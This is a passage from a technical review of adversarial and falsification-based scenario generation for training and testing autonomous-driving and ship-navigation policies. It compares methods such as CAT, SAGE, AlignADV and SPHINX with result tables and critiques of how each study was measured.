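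Here π is the policy, f is the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, and J is the policy's average total reward in that traffic. F is the set of behaviours the tester accepts as realistic. The inner part finds the traffic in which a given policy has its lowest J, and the outer part finds the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

A made-up example shows why the search has to be repeated as the policy changes. A car can drive near either edge of its lane or slow down, and another car may cut in from the left or the right. The table gives the reward for each combination.

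| Policy | Cut-in from the left | Cut-in from the right | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the right edge | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Keep to the left edge | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Slow down | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the first search finds only cut-ins from the left. Training on them favours keeping to the right edge, which earns 9. If the tester never searches again, the policy will score well in training but do badly whenever a car cuts in from the right. A new search would find those cut-ins, but if they replaced all the old scenarios, the policy would switch to the left edge and do badly on cut-ins from the left. If the pool contains equal numbers of both, the two edge policies average 5.5 and slowing down averages 6, so training favours slowing down, which also has the best worst-case result.

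In practice, training only approximates the objective, because the search finds bad scenarios but not necessarily the worst one, and the policy learns to raise its average reward over the pool. The ship study also departs from the objective in that its search lowers the robustness score of the traffic rules instead of the reward. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) describes training more simply, treating recorded traffic, gradually harder scenarios and adversarial ones as approaches that differ mainly in how the developer constructs the distribution of training scenarios.

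### From a learned opponent to a falsifier

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trained two policies against each other. One controlled a simulated robot, such as a walking machine or a pole balanced on a cart. The other, the adversary, pushed the robot at chosen points and received the negative of the robot's reward. The policies took turns learning, with one held fixed while the other trained. The adversary learned sensible attacks, such as pushing an already tilting pole further over.

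The researchers hoped that a robot used to being pushed would also cope with errors in the simulator, since unexpected friction acts on a robot much like an extra force. When they changed the robots' mass or friction after training, the robots trained with an adversary generally kept more of their reward. Without such changes, the best policy trained with an adversary earned 7 to 8% more on a running task and a walking task, and about 1% less on hopping and swimming.

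Two policies that learn at the same time can fail to settle. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites work showing this can happen even in linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory.

Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned adversary with the falsification tool S-TaLiRo. The policy controlled the acceleration of a car following another on a straight road, and the safety property required the car never to hit the one in front or drive backwards. The policy first trained for 200,000 steps in recorded traffic, because an adversary that interfered earlier slowed its learning. Then, every ten training rounds, the tool searched for ten new ways for the car in front to start and brake. The car in front always started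 far enough ahead to make a collision avoidable.

They trained ten policies with each method and tested them in 28,037 scenarios based on recordings from German motorways. The table shows how often the car hit the one in front.

| Training | Braking assistant | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 4.59% | 0.24% |
| Learned adversary | 2.70% | 0.17% |
| Falsification | 0.015% | 0% |

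For the braking assistant, falsification reduced the average number of collisions from about 1,290 to about 4. Wang and colleagues suggest that a learned adversary looks for scenarios with low reward, which are not always dangerous. This can't be the whole explanation for the braking assistant, because the policy lost reward only by colliding or reversing. A more likely reason is that the adversary received only this pass/fail signal, while the falsification tool could use a robustness score to guide its search towards a collision.

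The braking assistant could also have earned the highest possible reward by stopping and staying stopped, so its low collision rate alone doesn't show that it drove well. The cruise-control result is smaller but more convincing, because that policy lost reward for driving slower than the car in front. It avoided every collision and earned slightly more total reward than with the other two methods.

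### Closed-loop adversarial training for driving

Running a full search for every new scenario is slow when training needs many thousands of them. *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training; Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes adversarial scenarios from recorded traffic much faster. It takes 500 nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings and changes the path of one other vehicle after the first second.

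For each scene, a network that predicts traffic proposes 32 paths the other vehicle might take, with a probability for each. The program also keeps the last five paths that the tested car drove in that scene. It checks all 160 combinations for overlapping vehicle outlines and gives each proposed path a score:

(probability of the path) × (share of the tested car's recent paths that it would hit).

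The full formula also weights the recent paths by how likely the policy was to drive them, and slightly discounts later collisions. The program replays the scene with the highest-scoring path. Suppose one path has a probability of 0.10 and would hit four of the five recent paths, and another has a probability of 0.30 and would hit one. Without the weighting and discount, their scores are 0.08 and 0.06, so the program picks the first. Including the probability keeps the other vehicle's driving plausible, and using recent paths fits the attack to the current policy.

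CAT chooses another vehicle's path without first simulating the scene, so the tested car may react in a new way and avoid the crash. Against a trained driving policy, the chosen paths caused a crash in 69% of 100 scenes. An earlier method, STRIVE, caused crashes in 66% but took 153 seconds per scene, compared with about 3 seconds for CAT.

Zhang and colleagues trained driving policies from scratch on 400 of the scenes, using four kinds of traffic, and tested them on the other 100. "Pre-generated" attacks used the same path-selection method, but the program made them once, before training, and aimed them at the original human driver's path. Route completion measures how far the car got along its route.

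| Training traffic | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
| Pre-generated attacks | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
| Attacks regenerated during training (CAT) | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence here for regenerating failures, but they differ in two ways. The pre-generated attacks were older, and they targeted a human driver, whose path the policy may never have followed. Using a fixed set of attacks generated against an early version of the policy would have isolated the effect of regeneration.

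CAT also generated the adversarial traffic used for testing, which favours the policy trained on its attacks. Recorded traffic is a fairer test, and training on CAT's attacks cut the crash rate there by about a third with almost no loss of progress. Training on hand-written attacks also made the policy safer, but so cautious that it covered less of its route. Even the best policy crashed in more than one scene in eight, and the attacker was always a car, never a cyclist or pedestrian.

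Researchers still use this approach. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a policy in the same kind of loop, with attacks that include sudden cut-ins. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in CAT. CAT's attacks aim only at collisions, so they miss other failures such as leaving the road. Also, the network that proposes paths never changes, so as the policy improves, paths that could still defeat it become rare among the proposals. As a remedy, the paper proposes retraining that network during the loop. The program estimates how much reward the current policy would earn against each path and trains the network to prefer paths with lower estimates.

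### Results for ships

Müller and colleagues compared policies trained with the pool to a baseline trained on random traffic. In the baseline's training, the second ship began in the same kinds of position, but its steering and speed varied randomly. They trained three kinds of policy with the pool, each using a different search method: CMA-ES, simulated annealing or *particle swarm optimisation*. The last of these moves a group of candidate scenarios through the scenario space, drawing each towards its own best result so far and the group's best result. The team trained ten policies of each kind from different random seeds.

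They also tried to make the baseline strong by using 90 runs to tune the learning algorithm's settings for random traffic. They then kept those settings for the other policies.

Every policy was tested on two sets of 10,000 scenarios: an ordinary set with random traffic, and a falsifying set sampled from the training pools across search methods, seeds and stages of training. The table gives averages over the ten seeds, with the range across the three search methods in the last column.

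| | Trained on random traffic | Trained with a search |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary scenarios** | | |
| Reached the goal | 75% | 44–47% |
| A give-way rule applied | 21% | 33–38% |
| Complied when a rule applied | 78% | 89–90% |
| Broke a rule, share of all runs | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
| **Falsifying scenarios** | | |
| A give-way rule applied | 66% | 47–50% |
| Complied when a rule applied | 36% | 72–73% |
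| Broke a rule, share of all runs | 42% | 13% |

The three search methods gave almost the same results, so the choice among them made little difference here.

The rise in compliance from 78% to about 90% overstates the benefit in ordinary traffic. The policies trained with a search got into more encounters, so they had more chances to break a rule. As a share of all runs, violations fell only from 4.3% to about 3.6%, which is within the normal variation between seeds. The two compliance rates also describe different encounters, because a ship's own course helps determine whether an encounter occurs. The baseline's encounters may have been harder because it avoided the easy ones.

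The policies did behave differently during encounters. The margin by which they met the rules, converted to seconds as described earlier, rose from an average of 10.9 to between 15 and 17, a statistically significant difference. Many violations had a margin of about −20 seconds, which is roughly the time a ship needs to make the required turn, so in these cases the ship had not started turning. This happened more often with the baseline.

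On the falsifying scenarios, the baseline broke a rule in 42% of runs and the pool-trained policies in 13%, a difference too large to come from the number of encounters alone. The test somewhat favoured the pool-trained policies because the scenarios came from their training. But each of the 30 policies had its own pool, so on average only about one scenario in 30 came from the pool of the policy being tested. The searches had also chosen the scenarios to defeat versions of these policies, not the baseline.

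The study doesn't separate the effect of training on failures from the effect of training on more encounters. The search favours scenarios in which a rule applies, whereas most of the baseline's random scenarios probably gave it no practice in giving way. Random scenarios filtered to include an encounter would have been a useful comparison, like the random images in the perception studies. The study also counts only practice steps, leaving out up to 320 simulated runs for each new scenario. Müller and colleagues argue that the effort needed for a search stays roughly constant, while random traffic produces fewer useful scenarios as a policy improves. If so, searching is most useful when the developer needs very high compliance.

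### The cost of rule compliance

In ordinary traffic, the ship reached its goal in about 45% of runs, down from 75%. In the falsifying scenarios, it did so in only 26 to 31% of runs under each of the four kinds of policy.

Part of the reason is that the pool-trained ships turned further to avoid others, especially when crossing or overtaking. The time limit probably made these turns lead to more failures. The goal was typically about 10 km away, and the reward encouraged speeds of 7.5 to 10 m/s, at which a ship covers 9 to 12 km in 20 minutes. A ship that made a wide detour could easily run out of time. Müller and colleagues don't report how many of the unsuccessful ships were late and how many came too close to the other vessel, although the difference matters a lot when deciding whether to accept the trade-off.

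The reward also affected the result. The policy received 3 points for reaching the goal and another 3 for covering 10 km towards it, but lost 6 for breaking a rule, so one violation cancelled out the points for a successful voyage. In a training pool full of difficult encounters, a policy can score higher by avoiding penalties than by reaching the goal, and it gets little training in sailing efficiently when nothing is in the way.

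These policies missed the goal in more than half of ordinary runs and barely reduced the overall violation rate there, so they may not suit even an owner who would accept late arrivals in exchange for fewer collisions. They would be more attractive where difficult encounters are common. Training on adversarial scenarios doesn't always reduce completion this much, since CAT kept almost all of its route completion. However, CAT's measure included partly completed routes, while a ship that stopped just short of its goal counted as a failure.

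Müller and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard to the trained policy, a separate controller with proven behaviour that takes over whenever the policy proposes an action that would break the rules. The policy would then not have to learn perfect compliance from penalties alone, although an overcautious safeguard could also delay the ship. Mei, Nie and colleagues point out in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) that training on unsolvable scenarios can make a policy too cautious.

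### Explaining a failure before generating more

The searches described so far use only a run's outcome, such as a score or a collision. But two crashes with the same score may have different causes. One car may have noticed a hazard too late, while another noticed it in time but steered badly. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore diagnoses each failure first and then generates scenarios aimed at its apparent cause.

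Their program records a run and calculates three warning signs for each camera frame:

- the share of the network's attention that falls outside relevant areas, such as the road and other vehicles;
- how much the steering, throttle and brake commands vary when the network processes the same frame several times with small random changes;
- how abruptly the commands change from one frame to the next.

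The system uses a weighted sum of the three to find the most suspicious moments. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, examines the frames around each moment. It labels the driving as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and describes what went wrong. A language model then plans new scenarios containing the same difficulty, and a program turns the plans into simulator code. The system discards or repairs scenarios that don't run, are physically impossible, have traffic that breaks the rules or no longer contain the diagnosed problem. It adds the remaining scenarios to the original training data and retrains the driving network using the network's usual method, which may be reinforcement learning or imitation of an expert.

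In one example, a car met another driving towards it on the wrong side of the road. The oncoming vehicle was visible to the network, but the car kept accelerating with almost no steering and braked fully only in the last frame. The vision-language model labelled this hesitant. SPHINX generated variants that required the car to slow down early, and others that kept the oncoming vehicle but changed the background. After retraining, the car released the throttle and braked at about 40% well before the vehicles met.

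Do and colleagues tested four driving networks, including Dave-2, the network from the boundary study. They compared SPHINX with two other systems that use language models to create scenarios. The test covered cut-ins, sudden braking, parked cars pulling out, collisions at intersections and wrong-way drivers. A network succeeded if it completed a scenario without a violation.

| Retraining | Average success, range over four networks |
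|---|---|
| None | 22–37% |
| ChatScene | 42–54% |
| LLM-Attacker | 58–70% |
| SPHINX | 86–93% |

These are large gains, but the test has serious weaknesses. Its scenarios came from the three systems being compared, and Do and colleagues don't say how many each system supplied or whether they kept the test scenarios out of training. If SPHINX supplied many of them, its networks had trained on very similar situations. The study also gives no results for ordinary driving, so we can't tell whether the retrained cars became too cautious, as the ships may have. Wrong-way drivers are one of the five test categories, even though the traffic-rule check is supposed to reject scenarios that include them.

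It's also unclear how much the explanations contributed. When Do and colleagues covered the image regions that their method had identified as important, the steering changed, while covering random patches had almost no effect. This shows that the network used those regions in the 13 frames they tested, but not that the vision-language model correctly identified why the car crashed. The TaxiNet team tested its explanation directly by switching off the shadows and running the aircraft again. A comparable test for SPHINX would generate scenarios from the same failures without the diagnosis, or with a wrong one, and check whether retraining worked just as well.

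## Choosing which failures to train on

A search adds a scenario to the training pool because the current policy fails in it, but the policy can't learn from every failure. The car in the braking example needs 35 m to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road, so it hits an obstacle that appears 30 m ahead. If it reacted within 0.25 s instead of 0.5 s, it would need 5 m less and stop in time, so a policy trained on this scenario can earn a higher reward by reacting sooner.

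If the obstacle appears at 20 m, no car can stop at that speed. If every collision also carries the same penalty, every action earns the same reward, and training can't favor good braking over bad. A penalty that grew with impact speed would still favor early braking, since braking at once lowers the impact speed to about 9 m/s and braking after half a second lowers it only to about 15 m/s. Starting the scenario earlier could train the car to slow down where the view is blocked, which is more useful. At 14 m/s, the car can stop within 20 m even with its half-second reaction time.

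Unsolvable scenarios can also make a policy too cautious. If the policy cannot avoid a crash once the other vehicle attacks, it can lower its penalties only by staying away from traffic, for instance by crawling or stopping.

### Deciding whether a scenario is solvable

AlignADV, the training method that Mei and colleagues propose, counts a scenario φ as solvable if

max over π in Π of J(π, φ) ≥ δ.

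Π is the set of all possible policies, J is a policy's average total reward in the scenario, and δ is the lowest reward that counts as safe. The generator then searches for the solvable scenario in which the current policy has the lowest J. This is equivalent to removing unsolvable traffic from the set F in the max-min objective described earlier.

The best policy may differ from one scenario to the next. In the earlier table of cut-ins, keeping to the right edge earned 9 when the other car came from the left, and keeping to the left edge earned 9 when it came from the right. With δ at 7, both cut-ins are solvable, but none of the three policies reaches 7 in both. So even if every scenario in a pool is solvable, there may be no single policy that solves them all.

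No program can try every policy, so AlignADV uses one hand-written expert driver as a stand-in. The expert has access to the other vehicles' exact positions over the next few moments. It brakes hard if it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if a vehicle is closing in from behind and the road ahead is clear. A scenario passes if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.

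A single success by the expert proves that a scenario is solvable in the simulator, but the expert also fails some solvable scenarios. It always steers along its lane, so it fails wherever the only escape is to swerve. It also fails where the only safe response is to stop and wait, because it then completes less than 85% of the route. Conversely, its perfect foresight lets it solve some scenarios that a policy relying on cameras can't. For example, it can brake for a car that is still hidden behind a lorry, which the camera-based policy would see too late.

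*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of responses. The program inserts an extra vehicle into a recorded scene and tries avoidance manoeuvres that combine changes of speed with moves to the side. It keeps the scenario only if the car would crash by driving as recorded and at least one manoeuvre avoids the crash without leaving the road or hitting anyone else. When the search for attacks ignored the road and the surrounding traffic, none of the manoeuvres it tried avoided a crash in 15% of the resulting conflicts, compared with 1% when the search took them into account. The test covers a limited family of manoeuvres, and the surrounding traffic follows its recorded path whatever the car does.

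### Training only on solvable attacks

Like CAT, AlignADV uses a traffic-prediction network to propose 32 paths for the other vehicle in each recorded scene. The expert then drives against each path. The program pairs solvable paths with unsolvable ones and fine-tunes the network to prefer the solvable path in each pair. It uses *direct preference optimisation*, a method developed for language models, with the loss

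−log σ(β × (g₁ − g₂)).

Here, g₁ is the logarithm of the factor by which fine-tuning has changed the probability of the solvable path, and g₂ is the same for the unsolvable path. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.05. Before fine-tuning, g₁ and g₂ are both zero, so the loss is 0.693. If fine-tuning doubles the probability of the solvable path and halves that of the unsolvable one, the loss falls to 0.659. When all 32 paths are unsolvable, the program ranks paths higher if the expert gets further along them before crashing.

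Fine-tuning cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20. The reported percentages imply about 15,360 paths in total (32 for each of 480 scenes), so only 4% were unsolvable before fine-tuning. The attacks remained about as close, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after. But the same expert driver chose the preferred paths and judged the result, so the network may partly have learned to suit that driver.

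AlignADV also chooses which scenarios the policy practises. Every 25,000 training steps, it records how the current policy would act in 149 standard situations. A second network combines this record with data from earlier runs to predict the policy's chance of success in each stored scenario. AlignADV then samples each scenario in proportion to its predicted chance of failure, so a scenario with a 20% chance of success comes up eight times as often as one with a 90% chance. This sampling makes the solvability check more important, since a scenario that is impossible to survive would otherwise get the highest weight.

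Mei and colleagues trained policies on 382 scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested them on 98 others. The last column shows how many training steps a policy needed to bring its crash rate in recorded traffic below 16%.

| Training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% | 73.7% | Not reached |
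| CAT | 15.95% | 35.77% | 75.7% | 950,002 |
| Solvable attacks, sampled at random | 14.79% | 33.27% | 77.8% | 692,842 |
| Solvable attacks, sampled by predicted failure | 11.80% | 31.37% | 79.3% | 564,274 |

In recorded traffic, most of the improvement over CAT came from sampling scenarios by predicted failure. Switching to solvable attacks lowered the crash rate by 1.2 percentage points, which is about one test scene in 98 and less than the variation between training runs. Sampling by predicted failure lowered it by another 3 points. Two simpler methods, sampling by a fixed difficulty score and by the policy's past results, did no better than random sampling. The study didn't test the predictive sampler on CAT's unfiltered attacks, so it doesn't show how much the sampler's benefit depends on the attacks being solvable.

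The full method reached the 16% crash-rate threshold in 40.6% fewer steps than CAT. That figure depends heavily on the threshold, because CAT only got below 16% near the end of training, finishing at 15.95%. The step count also excludes preparation. Having the expert drive against 32 paths in each of 382 scenes takes up to about a million simulated steps, roughly as many as the training itself, although a developer could reuse the fine-tuned generator for later policies.

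### Overfitting to one generator

A policy may learn to avoid one generator's attacks without becoming equally good at avoiding those of others. Nie, Mei and colleagues tested for this in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), using their generator SAGE. To build SAGE, they fine-tuned two copies of a traffic-prediction network, one mainly for causing collisions and the other mainly for realistic driving. SAGE averages the two networks' weights in any proportion the tester chooses, so it can produce anything from ordinary driving to a violent cut-in without further training.

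They trained separate driving policies with SAGE, CAT, a generator built from hand-written rules, and recorded traffic alone. They tested each policy against every kind of traffic in 70 scenes held out of training. The table shows the collision rates.

| Policy trained with | SAGE's attacks | CAT's attacks | Hand-written attacks | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | **31%** | 30.7% | 33.4% | 16% |
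| CAT | 37% | **29.8%** | 38.9% | 18% |
| Hand-written attacks | 33% | 34.8% | **29.3%** | **13%** |
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% | 23% |

Against each generator's attacks, the policy trained with that generator collided least often, though some margins are small. For example, against CAT's attacks, the collision rates of the policies trained with CAT and SAGE differ by less than one scene in 70.

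The measured benefit of training depends on which attacks are used for testing. The policy trained with CAT crashed 34% less often than the one trained on recorded traffic when tested against CAT's own attacks, but only 16% less often against those from the other two generators. Training on the hand-written attacks reduced crashes by 36% against those attacks and by 23 to 25% against the others. The benefit of training with SAGE carried over best, with reductions of 28 to 32% against all three sets of attacks.

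A falling failure rate against a developer's own adversarial generator is therefore weak evidence of safety. The policy may have learned a response that works only against that generator's typical manoeuvres, or the generator may have run out of effective attacks among the kinds of path its network or rules can produce. In either case the search finds fewer failures, even if other drivers could still cause them.

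A policy may also collide less because it has slowed down. The policy trained on hand-written attacks had the lowest collision rate in recorded traffic, but it drove about a third slower than the policy trained on recordings and completed 63% of its route, compared with 72%. The CAT policy completed 67%, although the original CAT study and Mei and colleagues found almost no loss of progress or even a gain. The SAGE policy completed 77%, so its lower collision rate didn't come from driving less.

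### Attacks on a car that reacts

Developers often report how many collisions a generator causes when the tested car replays its recorded drive. That car can't brake or swerve in response to an attack, so the count mostly measures whether the generator can steer one vehicle into another. Nie and colleagues also ran the attacks against three drivers that could react. For each driver, they recorded its path in the original scene, aimed an attack at that path, and ran the scene again with the driver in control.

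| Tested driver | Collisions caused by CAT | Collisions caused by SAGE, most aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded drive | 95% | 76% |
| Standard car-following rule | 43% | 34% |
| Trained policy | 30% | 28% |
| Rule-based expert with perfect information | 18% | 20% |

CAT clearly leads SAGE in replay, but that lead almost disappears against the trained policy and reverses against the expert, so a ranking based on replay poorly predicts which generator will challenge a real system. The figures also depend on which trained policy is driving, since the original CAT study measured 69% against a different one.

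The last row also suggests how often attacks are unsolvable. In AlignADV's tests, an expert of similar design failed against only 4% of all the paths the network proposed. Here the expert crashed in 18% of the scenes with CAT's attacks, compared with 5% when SAGE was set to drive as realistically as possible. CAT picks the path most likely to cause a collision, so its attacks are probably unsolvable more often than the average proposed path. The filter may therefore matter more in training than the 4% suggests.

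A generator can recover some of the lost attacks by using information about how the car escaped. In *KG-ASG*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) first generate an attack from a description of a typical accident. These attacks cause a collision in 92.6% of scenes against a replayed car. When a reacting driver avoids the attack, their program checks the driver's path and braking, then tries another candidate or adjusts the end of the attack. This feedback raised the share of successful attacks by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the driver.

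### How much adversarial data to use

Even solvable and varied attacks can make up too much of the training data. TaxiNet got worse overall after fine-tuning on images from one runway intersection, and a driving network trained mostly on emergencies may similarly lose some of its ordinary driving skill. Xie and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning three driving networks (UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive) on different mixtures of ordinary and adversarial scenes. The networks learned by imitating example paths instead of from rewards. For the adversarial scenes, a program calculated an example path that avoided the inserted vehicle.

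Every network trained on the same number of examples, whatever the mixture. The 0% version used ordinary scenes rendered by the same software, so comparing the other networks with it separates the effect of the attacks from the effect of extra training on rendered images.

In the open-loop test, the researchers checked whether each three-second plan from the networks would hit anything in the adversarial scenes. In the closed-loop test, the network drove through reconstructions of ten original recorded scenes. The closed-loop score multiplies the share of the route completed by a mark for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time gap and driving comfortably. The best possible score is 1.

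| Share of training from the adversarial set | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-loop score** | | | | | |
| UniAD | 0.331 | **0.413** | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.304 |
| VAD | 0.185 | 0.221 | **0.245** | 0.220 | 0.214 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.297 | 0.306 | **0.348** | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| **Plans that end in a collision** | | | | | |
| UniAD | 19.3% | 17.6% | 18.1% | 17.0% | **16.9%** |
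| VAD | 21.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.8% | **19.5%** |
| DiffusionDrive | 19.1% | 17.9% | 17.8% | 17.2% | **16.7%** |

All three networks planned best in the adversarial scenes after training on the 100% mixture, but drove best after training on the 25% or 50% mixture. At 75% and 100%, UniAD drove worse than after training on no attacks. Its comfort score fell from 0.81 to about 0.4 at 75%, meaning it accelerated, braked or turned more abruptly. This decline didn't show up in the open-loop test, where every plan starts from the recorded position, so errors can't build up. Even on the original scenes, that test showed slightly fewer collisions at 75% and 100% than at 0%.

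The percentages overstate the amount of adversarial driving. The program produced an attack for only 549 of the 700 training scenes, and ordinary versions filled the gaps in the "100%" set. The best mixtures, 25% and 50%, therefore took roughly 20% and 39% of their scenes from actual attacks. Ten closed-loop scenes and one training run per mixture are too few to locate the best proportion precisely. The closed-loop scenes also came from the original recordings, so they don't show which mixture would be best for a car under attack.

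Other studies used far more attacks without the same decline. From halfway through training, SAGE and AlignADV both attack the policy in 90% of runs, and both improved driving in recorded traffic. Their policies learned from scratch by trial and error, whereas Xie and colleagues fine-tuned networks that could already drive, so a mixture that works for one training method may not suit another. Many attacks fail against a car that reacts, so a run that contains an attack may still give the policy plenty of ordinary driving practice.

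### The same scenarios, two driving networks

The benefit also depends on the network that learns from the failures. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) took ordinary recorded drives and moved one vehicle onto a collision course. They paired each scenario with a path that avoided the crash by steering or braking. They then fine-tuned UniAD and another network, SparseDrive, on 100 generated scenarios and 100 ordinary scenes. They tested both networks on NeuroNCAP, an existing closed-loop benchmark that uses different rendering software.

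| Collision rate on NeuroNCAP | UniAD before | UniAD after | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle | 90.2% | 94.0% | 69.0% | 50.6% |
| Stationary vehicle | 33.1% | 23.1% | 56.3% | 19.7% |
| Vehicle from the side | 76.8% | 78.4% | 32.8% | 14.4% |
| All | 66.7% | 65.2% | 52.7% | 28.2% |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half. UniAD's barely changed, and with 2,000 runs per version, a 1.5-point difference could be due to chance.

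The open-loop results had suggested the opposite. On 20 generated scenarios kept out of training, the average distance between UniAD's three-second plans and the example path fell from 16.8 m to 2.0 m after training, while SparseDrive's rose from 2.0 m to 2.4 m. UniAD had learned to copy the example paths closely, but this did little to help it avoid collisions when it drove.

Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the networks plan. SparseDrive chooses from a list of typical path shapes and then adjusts its choice. The researchers added nine evasive shapes to the original 18, but UniAD had no such list. Adding the shapes without training raised SparseDrive's collision rate to 57.0%, so they weren't enough by themselves. The study doesn't test the explanation by training SparseDrive on the scenarios but without the new shapes. It also has no version trained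 further on only the ordinary scenes, so it separates the effect of the attacks from that of more training less cleanly than *RiskStage* does.

Training also made SparseDrive worse on ordinary recordings, even though half of its training scenes were ordinary. Its average three-second error rose from 0.95 to 1.62 m, and its rate of planned collisions rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. Its closed-loop performance peaked after two passes through the training data and then declined. The researchers reported results for the version from the second pass, but trained UniAD for all five passes.

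### Making the training more reliable

One remedy is to limit what the attacking vehicle may do. Nie and colleagues note that CAT sometimes produces cars that spin on the spot. SAGE penalises such movements, along with very sharp turns and braking or accelerating harder than about 7 m/s². It also ranks any path that stays on the road above any path that leaves it, however effective the attack. Without this rule, SAGE caused fewer collisions against a replayed car (66% instead of 76%) and crossed solid lines far more often. But even realistic attacks can be unsolvable, so a generator also needs a solvability check.

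Another approach is to increase the difficulty gradually, because a new policy that can't yet follow a lane would learn little from an emergency. SAGE attacks in 10% of runs at first and raises this to 90% by the middle of training, while making the attacks more aggressive. AlignADV starts with no attacks and reaches 90% at the same point. Neither study tested its schedule separately, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

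Difficulty may also be the wrong basis for a training schedule. *Lamarck's Driving School* argues that the riskiest, hardest or most realistic scenarios do not necessarily produce the best driver, and it searches for effective mixtures of training scenarios instead. At each stage, its program trains several policies on different mixtures and tests them. It carries the best policies forward with what they have learned, and combines and alters their mixtures to create new ones. The most useful kind of challenge changed from stage to stage. The full method reduced the shortfall in driving performance by up to 25% compared with the baseline, and a fixed schedule based on the winning mixtures reduced it by 19%. The search takes a lot of computation because the program has to train a policy to evaluate each mixture, but other developers can use the fixed schedule without repeating the search.

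Keeping ordinary driving in the mixture protects existing skills, but only a test can show whether it worked. The test should cover recorded traffic and report progress as well as crashes, because a car may crash less just by driving slowly. It should also include adversarial scenarios from a generator not used in training. When Xie and colleagues tested their 100% versions on scenarios from two other generators, collisions fell in all six comparisons, but in five of them the relative reduction was smaller than on their own scenarios. On one of the outside sets, UniAD's collision rate fell only from 21.33% to 21.25%.

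An outside generator stops being an independent test once developers use it to choose between versions. Theocharous and colleagues picked SparseDrive's second training pass because of its closed-loop results, and NeuroNCAP is the only closed-loop test they describe. If they used NeuroNCAP to choose, the 28.2% is slightly too favourable, although picking the best of five versions can hardly explain a 24-point fall. *Lamarck's Driving School* avoids the problem by selecting its policies on one set of scenarios and reporting their final performance on another.

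## What a search that finds nothing shows

A search that uses up its budget without finding a counterexample leaves open whether a failure exists, how likely the system is to fail in use, and how much of the scenario space has been tried. Falsification can answer only the first question, and only by finding a failure. More computing power would not remove this limit. *On Falsification of Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lidén Eddeland, 2022) points out that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a property holds for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching.

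A search may also find nothing because the search method is weak. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, ran CMA-ES from 50 random starting points on a simulated automatic transmission, and 12 searches found a violation of the rule being tested. When they added a second requirement to the rule, none of the 50 searches found a violation, even though every run that broke the old rule also broke the new one. The searches failed because the addition had changed the score that guided them.

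### Counting scenarios and combinations

Dividing the range of each of six parameters into ten intervals gives a million cells. A search with 4,000 runs, like the TaxiNet one, can reach at most 0.4% of them, and each run tests only one point in its cell.

This figure is too pessimistic for failures that depend on only a few parameters. The braking failures depend on distance and grip. TaxiNet's trouble with clouds also depended on the time of day, since clouds made its performance worse in the morning and better in the afternoon. Testers therefore also count how many combinations of parameter values their runs cover. Six parameters form 15 pairs, each with 100 combinations of steps, for a total of 1,500. One run covers 15 of these, one for each pair. The table shows what 4,000 uniformly random runs would cover on average.

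| Parameters in the combination | Number of combinations | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 98% |
| 4 | 150,000 | 33% |
| 5 | 600,000 | 4% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

A search of 4,000 runs is more than enough to find a failure that needs two particular conditions at once, but would probably miss one that needs five. The number of runs needed also depends on how finely each condition's range is divided. TaxiNet veered off the runway when it started within a particular 150 m stretch. If that runway is divided into tenths, each step is about 200 m, so a run could start in the right step and still miss the stretch.

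### Measuring how evenly the tests are spread

*Dispersion* is the distance from the most isolated point in the scenario space to the nearest test. If a tester varies only the obstacle's distance, between 20 and 100 m, and has run scenarios at 50 and 80 m, the most isolated point is 20 m, which is 30 m from the nearest test. Corso and colleagues note that dispersion is hard to compute with many parameters and can be overly conservative. They describe an average version that uses a grid of points with spacing δ:

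coverage = 1 − (average distance from a grid point to the nearest test, counting at most δ) / δ.

With grid points every 20 m, the distances for the two tests are 20 (capped), 10, 10, 0 and 20 m. They average 12 m, so coverage is 1 − 12/20 = 40%. With grid points every 10 m, the same two tests give 22%. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the tester also reports the grid spacing.

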